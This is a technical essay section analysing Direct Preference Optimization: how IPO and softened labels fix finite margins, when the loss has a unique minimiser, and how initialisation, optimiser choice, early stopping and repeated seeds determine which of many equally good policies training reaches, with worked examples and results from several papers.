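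### Finite margins with IPO and softened labels

Their own remedy is IPO, the squared loss from the previous section. For a single label it is

( h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2β) )²,

where they write τ for β. The best difference between the log-ratios is 1/(2β), which is finite. In terms of the margin the target is ½ instead of 1, which only rescales β.

When labellers disagree, the best difference is the average over the labels, which is (2p − 1)/(2β) if a share p of the labellers favours y₁. The table compares the factor by which π(y₁)/π(y₂) must change relative to the reference under each method.

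| Share of labels for y₁ | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 59,049 | 12 |
| 9/10 | 9 | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| All | Infinite | Infinite | 148 |

With IPO, β therefore still controls the distance from the reference when all labels agree. Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference makes equally likely, and every label prefers y₁. IPO then gives y₁ a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. With DPO, the probability is 100% at all three values of β.

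One can also use the DPO loss with the soft label 1 − ε from the previous section. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* lists this variant, cDPO, among the modifications that reduce DPO's overfitting. With ε = ¼, the best margin for a single label is log 3, the same as for a three-to-one vote.

In the win graph, softening adds a small fraction of a win in the opposite direction to every comparison. Every edge in a group then has arrows in both directions, so the group meets Ford's condition. Statisticians have used a similar method for sports rankings and other paired comparisons. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) alters the win counts so that the graph is always strongly connected, which guarantees a unique finite fit.

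Fisch and colleagues obtain a finite margin by adding a penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is based on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that has positive probability under the reference. For a single pair, if the penalty is estimated from that pair's two responses and π(y_w) is held fixed, the best margin is log(α − 1), where α > 1 is the weight of the preference loss relative to the penalty. With α = 4, the best margin is again log 3.

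IPO and softened labels change which margin is best for a pair, but the loss still depends on the policy only through the margins, so neither determines the probability of unseen responses.

IPO and softened labels reduce the amount of data that uniqueness requires. With either one, the comparisons only have to connect all N responses, which takes N − 1 pairs. With ordinary DPO labels, a unique finite minimum requires at least N labels, because every response needs at least one win and each label supplies only one. For N = 3, the three labels A > B, B > C and C > A are enough.

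### Uniqueness when the data cover every response

Some results show that the population DPO loss has exactly one minimiser. They assume that the process that generates pairs draws responses from a distribution μ that can produce every response.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove one for IPO. They draw both responses of a pair independently from μ and assume that μ and the reference policy give positive probability to exactly the same responses. Among all policies that also give positive probability to exactly these responses, the IPO loss then has a single minimum, both locally and globally. For the proof they write π(y) as proportional to exp(s(y)), which makes the loss a quadratic function of the scores s. Its second-order part is

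Σ μ(y) μ(y′) (s(y) − s(y′))²,

summed over all pairs of responses. If every μ(y) is positive, this sum is zero only when all the scores are equal. Adding a constant to all scores is therefore the only flat direction, and it does not change the policy. They also give an example in which μ never draws one of three responses and the loss has infinitely many solutions.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, apply the same idea to DPO in the proof of their Proposition 27. Their β is the reciprocal of the one in the DPO loss, so a large β in their paper means weak regularisation. Write θ for the vector of implicit rewards and v for a direction in which to change it. The curvature of the population loss in that direction is

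Σ μ_i μ_j σ′(θ_i − θ_j) (v_i − v_j)², summed over i < j,

where σ′, the slope of the logistic function, is always positive. If every μ_i is positive, the curvature is zero only when all entries of v are equal, so the loss is strictly convex apart from the constant that probabilities fix. From this the proof concludes that the population DPO loss has a unique optimum. It does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

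Strict convexity guarantees at most one finite minimum, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. For example, e^(−x) is strictly convex and has no minimum. Similarly, if a prompt has only two responses and people always prefer the same one, the best margin is infinite even though μ covers both responses. A minimum is guaranteed to exist if we also assume that every response has some chance of beating every other, which the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards implies. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explicitly assume that a minimum exists when they prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, and Chen and colleagues assume a bounded optimum in a later theorem about repeated rounds of training.

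*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that a related loss has exactly one minimiser if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r, the data distribution covers all pairs of responses, and the policy has a free parameter for each response. That minimiser is the policy proportional to exp(r(x,y)/α), where α > 0 controls how spread out the policy is. The loss has no other stationary points at which training could get stuck.

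Uniqueness does not make the optimum independent of how developers collect the data. Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every μ that covers all responses if and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. No set of rewards reproduces this, because the first two figures would imply that A beats C 98.8% of the time. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the optimum depends on the sampling as follows:

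| Share of samples (A, B, C) | DPO optimum (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.17 |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.28 |

Each optimum is unique for its own sampling distribution, and collecting more labels from the same distribution would not bring them closer together.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows in Lemma 1 that when coverage is incomplete, the population loss leaves the same kind of freedom as a finite dataset. The loss does not determine the total probability of the responses the data can contain, or how the remaining probability is divided among the other responses.

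The RLHF optimum gives no probability to responses that the reference policy rules out. The DPO loss enforces this only for responses the data can contain, so a minimiser may produce other responses that the reference never would. Kim and colleagues describe the loss as a flat plateau where the reference policy produces responses that the data do not cover. Widening the data distribution shrinks that plateau, which is one of their arguments for collecting new pairs during training.

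If developers sample pairs from a language model without restricting which tokens it can choose, μ formally covers every response, because the model gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability. But the curvature in Chen and colleagues' proof contains the product μ_i μ_j, which is tiny for most pairs.

In the example from the beginning, A has reward log 2, B and C have reward 0, β = 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the process that generates pairs draws C once in a million samples and otherwise draws A and B equally often. The population loss has a unique minimiser, the RLHF optimum, which gives C 14%. The policy (0.294, 0.147, 0.559), which gives C 56%, has a loss only about 0.0000009 higher. A dataset of 92,000 pairs, the size of TL;DR, would have about an 83% chance of not containing C, in which case the empirical loss would not constrain C's probability.

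## What decides which of these policies training reaches?

A training run ends with one policy, even when the data and the loss allow many. The optimiser starts from particular parameters and changes them step by step. The final policy depends on the whole path it takes, and therefore on the starting parameters, the architecture, the choice of optimiser, the order of the data and the number of steps.

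### One free logit per response

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number s(y), a logit, for each response to a prompt:

π(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)).

The denominator is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the margin m, which is β(s(y_w) − s(y_l)) plus a constant from the reference policy. The derivatives of the loss −log σ(m) are therefore

- −βσ(−m) for the logit of y_w,
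- +βσ(−m) for the logit of y_l,
- zero for every other logit.

Each step of gradient descent raises the logit of y_w by ηβσ(−m), where η is the learning rate, and lowers the logit of y_l by the same amount. The factor σ(−m) is the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, so the steps shrink as the margin grows. The logits of unseen responses never move. Their probabilities change because the softmax denominator changes, but all by the same factor, so they keep their initial proportions relative to one another.

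Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same equal and opposite updates for a neural network. They assume that the gradients of different logits are about equally long and nearly at right angles to each other. For β = 1, one pass over the data then changes the probability of response i by

Δπ(y_i) = γ π(y_i) ( w_i − Σ_j w_j π(y_j) ),

where γ is a step size and w_i adds up the upward and downward pushes that the pairs give to response i. An unseen response has w_i = 0, so every unseen response changes by the same percentage.

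With a single pair, that percentage is proportional to π(y_l) − π(y_w). Unseen responses therefore gain probability while y_w is less likely than y_l, and lose it once y_w is more likely. For example, if y_w, y_l and an unseen response start with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, training to a margin of log 10 with β = 1 changes these to about 0.39, 0.24 and 0.37.

In the main example, all three responses start with probability 1/3, β = 1, and the soft label is 10/11. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.305 at every policy that makes y_w ten times as likely as y_l. Gradient descent raises the logit of y_w by 1.151, lowers that of y_l by the same amount, and ends at probabilities (0.71, 0.07, 0.22).

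Training could not have reached every minimiser. For a hard label, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives (0.2, 0, 0.8) as an example of a policy with zero DPO loss. If the three responses start with equal probability and each has its own logit, gradient descent never gets near that policy, because the third response's probability can only fall from 1/3.

The same reasoning works for any number of pairs. Each pair pushes one logit up and another in the same group down by the same amount, so each group's average logit doesn't change. When a finite minimum exists, the loss determines the differences between logits within each group, and the starting point determines each group's average. Together these determine a single policy, which is the minimiser closest to the starting point in logit space.

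The loss limits the set of policies where training can end, and the path training takes determines which one it reaches. A different path may lead to a different policy, and the loss does not make either one more correct.

Changing only the optimiser can change which policy training reaches. Suppose labellers preferred A to B and A to C, nobody judged D, and all four start at 25%. With the same soft labels as before, A must end up ten times as likely as B and as C. Gradient descent raises A's logit twice as much as it lowers B's or C's, and D ends at 15%. The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so A's logit rises no faster than B's and C's fall. The average logit of A, B and C therefore falls, and D ends at 21%, although the loss is the same as under gradient descent.

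### When responses share parameters

In a language model, all responses share the same weights. The most extreme case is a policy with a single weight θ. Each response has a fixed feature f(y), a number representing what the network has computed about it, and its logit is θ f(y). Let the features of y_w, y_l and the unseen response be 1, 0 and 2, and start from θ = 0, so all three again have probability one third. The margin is now θ, and the loss is lowest at θ = log 10. The logits are then log 10, 0 and 2 log 10, which give the three responses probabilities of about 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90.

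The loss is 0.305, the same as with separate logits, but the unseen response has 90% of the probability instead of 22%. The labels record only that y_w is better than y_l, but the model could fit them only by raising the logit of every response with a large feature value, including the unseen one.

The outcome depends heavily on the feature of the unseen response:

| Feature of the unseen response | y_w | y_l | Unseen response |
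|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.071 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.901 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

Every row has the same loss. A feature of 0.5, halfway between those of y_w and y_l, gives the result for separate logits.

Now suppose that random initialisation draws this feature's value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. About 29% of random seeds would then produce a model that gives the unseen response more than half the probability, and about 23% would produce one that gives it less than 5%, even though all these models would have the same loss.

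A model with one weight is unrealistic. If each response instead has 100 independent random features, the chance similarities between responses mostly average out, and the unseen response typically ends with a probability between 20% and 25%, close to the result for separate logits. Having many parameters therefore helps only if the features are unrelated. An unseen paraphrase of y_w has nearly the same features as y_w, so its probability rises too, however many parameters the model has.

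For a general network, one small step of gradient descent on a single pair changes the logit of any response y by about

ηβσ(−m) [ K(y, y_w) − K(y, y_l) ],

where K(y, y′) is the inner product of the gradients of the two logits with respect to the parameters. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a step that raises one response also raises another. An unseen response gains on other unseen responses if its gradient resembles that of y_w more than that of y_l. With separate logits, K is 1 for a response with itself and 0 otherwise, which gives back the equal and opposite updates.

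Two DPO runs from the same checkpoint begin with the same kernel, so random initialisation matters less here than in training a network from scratch. It matters again when developers add new parameters, such as the low-rank adapters discussed below.

### The maximum-margin direction

With hard labels, the DPO loss usually has no finite minimiser, so gradient descent cannot converge to the nearest one. The relevant theory comes from research on implicit bias, the tendency of an optimiser to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

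Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study logistic regression with a weight vector w and examples x₁, …, x_n. They assume the data are separable, meaning that some w makes w·x_i positive for every example. The loss then approaches zero only as w becomes infinitely long, and many directions achieve this. They prove that gradient descent with a small enough step size, from any starting point, behaves as

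w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps and ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·x_i ≥ 1 for all i. The remainder ρ(t) is bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of w therefore converges to that of ŵ, which is the maximum-margin direction, the one that keeps the worst-fitted example as far as possible on the correct side.

The reason is the exponential tail of the logistic loss. Late in training, each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−w·x_i). The examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, then dominate the gradient, and w grows in a direction that is a linear combination of them alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, compares this with linear regression, where gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm. In both cases, the algorithm selects one of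 infinitely many solutions that fit the training data.

A maximum-margin solution need not be a sensible policy, as applying the theorem to the three responses shows. With separate logits, the pair corresponds to the vector (1, −1, 0), so ŵ is (½, −½, 0). The probability of y_w tends to one, and that of the unseen response shrinks like 1/√t. With one shared weight and features 1, 0 and 2, ŵ is 1, and the logits grow like log t, 0 and 2 log t. The probability of the unseen response then tends to one, and that of y_w shrinks like 1/t. The theorem makes the maximum-margin direction unique once the features are fixed, but whether that direction favours the response people preferred depends on the features.

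Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is also slow. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves the distance. A DPO run of a few epochs may therefore stop while the policy is still far from that direction.

Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient descent and that an adaptive method such as Adam changes the bias. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) summarises later theory in which Adam and its variant AdamW can converge to solutions whose geometry differs from that of solutions found by stochastic gradient descent. Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, so the maximum-margin theorem does not directly apply to that training.

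### DPO in the neural-tangent-kernel regime

Sasaki and Sato (2026) apply the theorem to DPO in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* to explain why DPO changes relatively few of a model's parameters. Their analysis also bears on how training selects a solution.

They approximate the margin of pair i by a linear function of the parameter change Δθ:

m_i ≈ Φ_i·Δθ, with Φ_i = β( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ),

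where both gradients are those at the start of training. There is no constant term, because DPO normally starts at the reference policy, where all margins are zero. The DPO loss then becomes logistic regression with the vectors Φ_i as examples. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the parameters follow

Δθ(T) = Σ A_i(T) Φ_i,

where A_i(T) is the integral of σ(−m_i) over the training time T. A pair that the model fits early soon stops adding to its weight A_i, while a hard pair keeps adding.

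Their Lemma 1 states that if the pairs are separable, the direction of Δθ converges to the maximum-margin direction among the Φ_i as T grows. It follows from the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Separability is a mild assumption here because it holds whenever no Φ_i is a linear combination of the others, which is plausible with billions of parameters and perhaps 100,000 pairs. It fails if the same pair appears with opposite labels, because the two resulting vectors point in opposite directions.

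Sasaki and Sato tested whether the weights concentrate on few pairs. They trained GPT-2 Small and Medium on 1,000 pairs from the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset. The top 10% of pairs held about 11% of the total weight after one epoch and 40% to 44% after 1,000 epochs. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the share rose from about 11% to between 44% and 52% within three epochs. In a GPT-2 experiment with 100 pairs, their bound on the number of support pairs in the linearised model was at most 14 for GPT-2 Small and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

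This concentration fits the lemma but is fairly weak evidence for it, because any logistic loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already fits, whatever direction the parameters take. A sharper test would compare the actual change in parameters with the maximum-margin direction. Sasaki and Sato avoid computing that direction and instead use the margin that the trained model reached as a lower bound on the best margin.

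Their measurements also show that separate logits are a poor model of a real network. Between 4% and 20% of the entries are near zero in the gradient for a preferred response alone, compared with more than 90% in the difference Φ_i. The researchers attribute this to the tokens that the two responses share, because the contributions of those tokens cancel. If so, the two gradients overlap heavily, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption of Ma and colleagues that they are nearly orthogonal. Ma and colleagues argue that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and report a slightly different finding for real gradients, a negative average correlation. But an average over many responses can be near zero or negative even if similar responses have strongly aligned gradients.

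The log-probabilities also support this. In the GPT-2 Medium run with 100 pairs, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell from −247 after the first epoch to −308 after 1,000 epochs, while the average for dispreferred responses fell from −259 to −437. With separate logits and one pair per prompt, the preferred response could only have become more probable. Here both kinds of response lost probability, which went to responses outside the pairs.

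Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that linearisation may not hold throughout the training of a large model. The gradients can change as the parameters move, so that Φ_i no longer describes the pair. A linear approximation can also predict every margin correctly and still be badly wrong about unseen responses. In the example with one shared weight, the margin is exactly linear in θ, but the log-probability of the unseen response is not, because it contains the logarithm of the denominator. Its slope at the start is its feature minus the average feature, or 2 − 1 = 1. Extending that slope to θ = log 10 predicts a probability of ten times one third, or 333%, whereas the true value is 90%.

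### Starting points, optimisers, data order and adapters

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary one part of the DPO training path. Most compare benchmark scores rather than policies with matched losses, so they show that the path matters but don't isolate its effect on which minimiser training reaches.

The starting checkpoint can strongly affect which policy DPO reaches. For models that detect security vulnerabilities in code, *From SFT to RL* (2026) compared DPO after one and after five epochs of supervised fine-tuning. The longer fine-tuning improved the success rate after DPO by 34.9% in relative terms. For ORPO, a related method that combines supervised and preference training, the gain was 14.5%. On other tasks, the benefit may run out quickly. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) started DPO from a series of early fine-tuning checkpoints and found that results on AlpacaEval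 2, a test of instruction-following, followed the progress of fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had provided most of its benefit by step 150. The starting checkpoint is usually also the reference policy, so changing it changes the loss as well as the path training takes.

A comparison of optimisers is cleaner because the loss stays the same. *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) ran DPO with several optimisers on the same Mistral-7B checkpoint and UltraFeedback pairs. The average score over six benchmarks was 57.6 with AdamW, 59.6 with Muon and 61.1 with Soren, the optimiser the paper proposes. The gains were largest on tests of knowledge and mathematics, which the preference pairs constrain only indirectly. Some of the difference could still come from how far each optimiser reduced the loss.

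Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* that changing the optimiser changed which responses gained probability. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so favours flat regions of the loss. In a simplified model with fixed features, they showed that lowering a dispreferred response with ordinary gradient descent pushes probability towards the most probable alternative, which others have called the squeezing effect, and that a suitable form of sharpness-aware minimisation weakens this push. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on comparisons of web-based answers and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR summaries, sharpness-aware training in both cases raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall of dispreferred ones and kept the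 probability of the most probable response from rising.

The order of the training pairs also affects the result. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the pairs in stages of increasing difficulty. Its main version ended with a loss of 0.42, compared with 0.51 when the stages were in random order. Training on all pairs mixed together produced about three times as much variance in the loss as the curricula. Because the final losses differ, these runs cannot show how far apart two models with the same loss would be.

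Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, restrict the path more directly. As *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes, LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices A and B instead:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where r is the rank and α a scaling constant. Developers usually start B at zero and A at random values. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the first step of gradient descent changes W by −η(α/r)² G AᵀA, where full fine-tuning would change it by −ηG. The random matrix AᵀA filters the gradient, so two seeds send the model in different directions from the very first step.

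This filter may matter little in practice. *BA-DPO* (2026), which studies how DPO amplifies biases in preference data, compared a rank-32 adapter with full fine-tuning on a model with half a billion parameters. With a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, the adapter gave almost the same result. Its two measures of amplification were 0.95 and 0.99, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for full fine-tuning, and its KL divergence was 0.038, compared with 0.037. At forty times the learning rate, the amplification was stronger. The comparison used one seed and a few summary measures, so the two models may still have differed on particular responses, but it suggests that different ways of training can lead to very similar behaviour.

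### Early stopping as a selector

With hard labels, training has no natural end, so developers have to stop it somewhere. The stopping time sets the margins, and the rest of the path decides how much probability the unseen responses get. For the three responses that start at one third, with β = 1 and a hard label, this gives:

| Odds of y_w to y_l at stopping | DPO loss | Unseen response, separate logits | Unseen response, shared weight |
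|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.320 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.223 | 0.901 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.990 |

Stopping early keeps the unseen response near its starting probability in both columns. Further training lowers that probability in one column and raises it in the other.

The effect of β also depends on when training stops. For one pair with separate logits and small steps, the margin satisfies m + e^m = 1 + 2β²t, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. At t = 5.65, the ratio of y_w to y_l has grown by a factor of 10 with β = 1, but only by 1.7 with β = 0.1. At a thousand times that t, it has grown by about 11,000 with β = 1 and 10^20 with β = 0.1. A small β thus keeps the policy closer to the reference in a short run but moves it much further away in a long one. Adam mostly removes the slow start at small β, because it rescales small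 gradients, but it does not stop the later growth.

Trained models stay closer to the reference when β is larger, even though β has no such effect on the minimisers when each pair has a single label. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) attribute this to constraints on training such as early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity. For example, developers who train for one epoch at a fixed learning rate are in effect minimising the loss only over the policies that this number of updates can reach.

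They prove that DPO and RLHF can have different optima under the same constraint, even when RLHF uses the correct reward function. To test this, they trained policies over three possible responses with both methods, adding the same penalty to each as a form of weight decay. The two policies were practically identical without the penalty and moved far apart as its weight increased. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* also concludes that unavoidable training constraints obscure the equivalence of DPO and RLHF. The theory meant to justify DPO therefore doesn't cover everything that keeps it near the reference policy in practice.

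Stopping early can reduce the loss on new data. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study problems with more parameters than examples, where a logistic model generates the labels. With a suitable stopping time, the excess logistic loss on new data goes to zero as the number of examples grows. If gradient descent runs to convergence, this excess loss goes to infinity because the model becomes ever more certain about noisy labels. They also bound the distance between an early-stopped solution and one obtained by penalising the squared size of the weights. For linearised DPO, this suggests that stopping early acts roughly like a penalty on moving away from the starting parameters. This penalty differs from the KL divergence in RLHF, since equal distances in parameter space can mean very different changes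 in the policy.

Choosing when to stop is harder, because the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tracked this loss together with the win rate of the model's own responses. Checkpoints with a higher loss often had better win rates, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss was suboptimal. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of learning rates, β values and step counts across several model sizes. The settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark results. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not transfer to another.

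*ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards while training a vision-language model. Under standard DPO, the reward of preferred responses rose at first and declined markedly after step 1,000, while the reward of dispreferred responses was falling. The final margin was about 27, with an implicit reward of roughly +2 for preferred responses and −25 for dispreferred ones. A developer who watched only the margin would have had no reason to stop at step 1,000, even though preferred responses were more likely then than at the end of training.

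*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps for training customer-service agents. One setting improved the agent in the airline, retail and banking tasks, another reduced its banking score to 0.01, and a third made it fail airline and retail tasks it had previously handled. A partial remedy is to check whether the implicit reward of the preferred responses is positive, meaning that the model has become more likely to produce them. This was the best sign of a good checkpoint, and was more informative than the margin or the accuracy on preference pairs.

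## What do repeated runs on the same data show?

If the training path determines which of many policies a run reaches, two runs that differ only by chance could end with the same loss but different policies. In an appendix to their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a toy problem small enough to track the probability of every possible response. Others have since repeated DPO runs on language models and mostly found similar results from one run to the next.

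### Twenty-seven trajectories and one preference

The toy problem is a tree. The policy starts at a single state and picks one of three actions, a₀, a₁ or a₂. Each action leads to a different state, just as each token that a language model adds produces a different text. A second action leads to one of nine leaves, and any third action ends the sequence. The tree therefore has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 states and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 trajectories, which correspond to the responses to one prompt.

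Rafailov and colleagues used a recurrent neural network as the policy. Such a network reads a sequence step by step and applies the same weights at every step, so what it learns about one trajectory affects the others. They first fine-tuned it on three demonstrations:

- a₀, a₀, a₀
- a₁, a₁, a₀
- a₂, a₂, a₂

They then trained it on a single preference pair, in which the second of these trajectories beats the first. They used only one pair to exaggerate the shortage of comparisons in real preference datasets. They tried the DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF losses, each with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

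A policy over 27 trajectories has 26 free dimensions. The pair can fix only one, the ratio between the probabilities of its two trajectories, which leaves 25 free. If we ignore the third action, which doesn't affect where the sequence ends, there are nine trajectories and the pair leaves seven dimensions free.

At a margin of 1, where the IPO and SLiC-HF losses reach zero, the DPO loss is 0.313 and still falling. A margin of 1 requires multiplying the odds of the preferred trajectory against the dispreferred one by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.5, 22,026 for β = 0.1 and about 10^43 for β = 0.01.

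We can infer little about the preferred trajectory's probability from factors this large. If it starts at one third, it can at most triple, so nearly all of the change has to come from the dispreferred trajectory becoming less likely. The loss is the same whether the preferred trajectory ends with 99% of the probability or 1%, as long as the ratio between the two trajectories' probabilities is the same.

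In the experiment, policies trained with each of the three losses tended to put a significant share of their probability on trajectories outside the pair, mostly on a few of them. The trajectories in the pair could become much less likely during training. Rafailov and colleagues saw consistent trends across the three values of β.

Some of the probability outside the preference pair may have been there before preference training. The demonstration a₂, a₂, a₂ is not in the pair, and a network that had learned the three demonstrations perfectly would already give it a probability of one third. So an outside share of about a third would not show that preference training had moved any probability there.

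The DPO run at β = 0.1 looked like an exception because the preferred trajectory seemed to keep a substantial share of the probability. Rafailov and colleagues caution that the DPO curves were very noisy, and they plot three more runs at the same β. They report similar noise for IPO and SLiC-HF. They take the noise as a sign that "multiple solutions exist for the DPO loss", each with a different amount of probability on trajectories outside the preference pair.

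### Why did the DPO curves differ?

That explanation fits the algebra, but other explanations also fit the curves. The paper plots probabilities and gives no table of final losses. With a single hard label, no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss, so each run stops at whatever margin it has reached. Two runs that stop at different margins have different losses, so a difference between their policies doesn't show that the same loss value allows both.

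The reference policy is another possible cause. The paper does not state whether the repetitions all started from one fine-tuned network or each began with new random weights and its own fine-tuning. If they were fine-tuned separately, each had its own reference policy and therefore its own DPO loss. Differences between the resulting policies would then not by themselves show that a single DPO loss has more than one minimiser.

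Each DPO stage uses the same single pair at every step, so neither data order nor sampling noise can explain the differences between stages. Four runs from the same network with the same settings would have been identical apart from rounding errors, unless the network used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The differences must therefore have come from the earlier stages, from dropout or from numerical noise that training amplified.

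Jumps within a single curve also reflect the training settings more than the number of minimisers. Overly large steps are a likely cause, since they can carry an IPO run back and forth across its best margin. With SLiC-HF, the gradient is exactly zero once the margin passes 1, so any later movement comes from something other than the loss, such as the optimiser's momentum.

If the policy had had separate logits for the three actions at each of the 13 states, gradient descent on the pair could only have made the preferred trajectory more likely. When that trajectory became less likely in the experiment, the cause must have been the recurrent network's shared weights (or the optimiser).

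In the three-response experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, only one limiting policy was possible, and DPO reached it with all ten random seeds. In the tree, the loss allows a 25-dimensional family of policies, and the runs gave different results. Both results match what the theory predicts.

The null-space proof doesn't depend on the runs. Four identical curves would not have refuted it, because a training procedure can reach the same minimiser every time. Repeated runs can measure how widely training spreads over the minimisers that the loss allows, but the tree experiment only illustrates that spread without measuring it.

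### Repeated runs of language models

Rafailov and colleagues trained language models with three losses, seven values of β and three model sizes. They ran each of the 63 configurations with only one seed, citing limited computing and money, so the variation between seeds in that setting is unknown.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated their DPO runs. They chose survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans have different most common answers, and used those two answers as each DPO pair. They varied the share of pairs that marked the Democratic answer as preferred from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then took the test answers that matched either group's most common answer and computed an agreement score, the share of these that matched the Democrats'.

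The study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone with longer training paths, some of which included group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples several answers to a question and learns from their relative rewards. Each path ran with three seeds. A new seed changed the data order, the random initialisation of the low-rank adapters and the answers sampled in GRPO, all at once.

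The table gives the standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds, in percentage points. Each figure is a root mean square over the 11 mixtures of labels.

| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

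SFT followed by DPO varied less than SFT alone on all three models, and Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO generally reduces sensitivity to the seed. If DPO runs usually reached very different minimisers, one might have expected DPO to increase the variation.

I would not draw strong conclusions from this comparison. The learning rate for DPO was 40 times smaller than for SFT, so DPO may simply have changed the models less. For each seed, the 11 DPO runs also started from the same SFT checkpoint, trained on a balanced mixture, whereas each SFT-only run started from the base model and was trained on its own mixture. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. For a single mixture with normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to six times the estimate. Averaging over 11 mixtures helps, but less than it would if the runs did not share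 a checkpoint.

The runs in the last row of the table also ended with DPO, yet they varied more than any other path on Llama and OLMo and less than any other on Qwen. On Llama, most of the variation came from the 0%, 50% and 100% mixtures. The standard deviation over the other eight was only 2.0 points, which implies about 10 points for these three. I suspect the 50% mixture contributed most of it, because its labels favor neither direction and small differences can decide the answer. On OLMo, the variation was just as large in the other eight mixtures.

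DPO may be passing on differences that earlier stages created. In another experiment that supports this, Liu and colleagues prepared 11 Llama checkpoints with agreement scores between 0.00 and 0.99 and trained each further on the same data. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the checkpoints stayed close to where they had started. A second round of SFT largely erased the differences, and every checkpoint reached a score of 0.5 at some mixture between 40% and 60%.

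This follows from the DPO loss. When labels split evenly, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the two answers the same probability ratio as the reference policy does. Here the reference policy was the starting checkpoint, so each run had a different reference and thus a different loss. The runs used the same preference data but produced very different policies because they started from different checkpoints. A test of non-identifiability has to start all runs from the same checkpoint.

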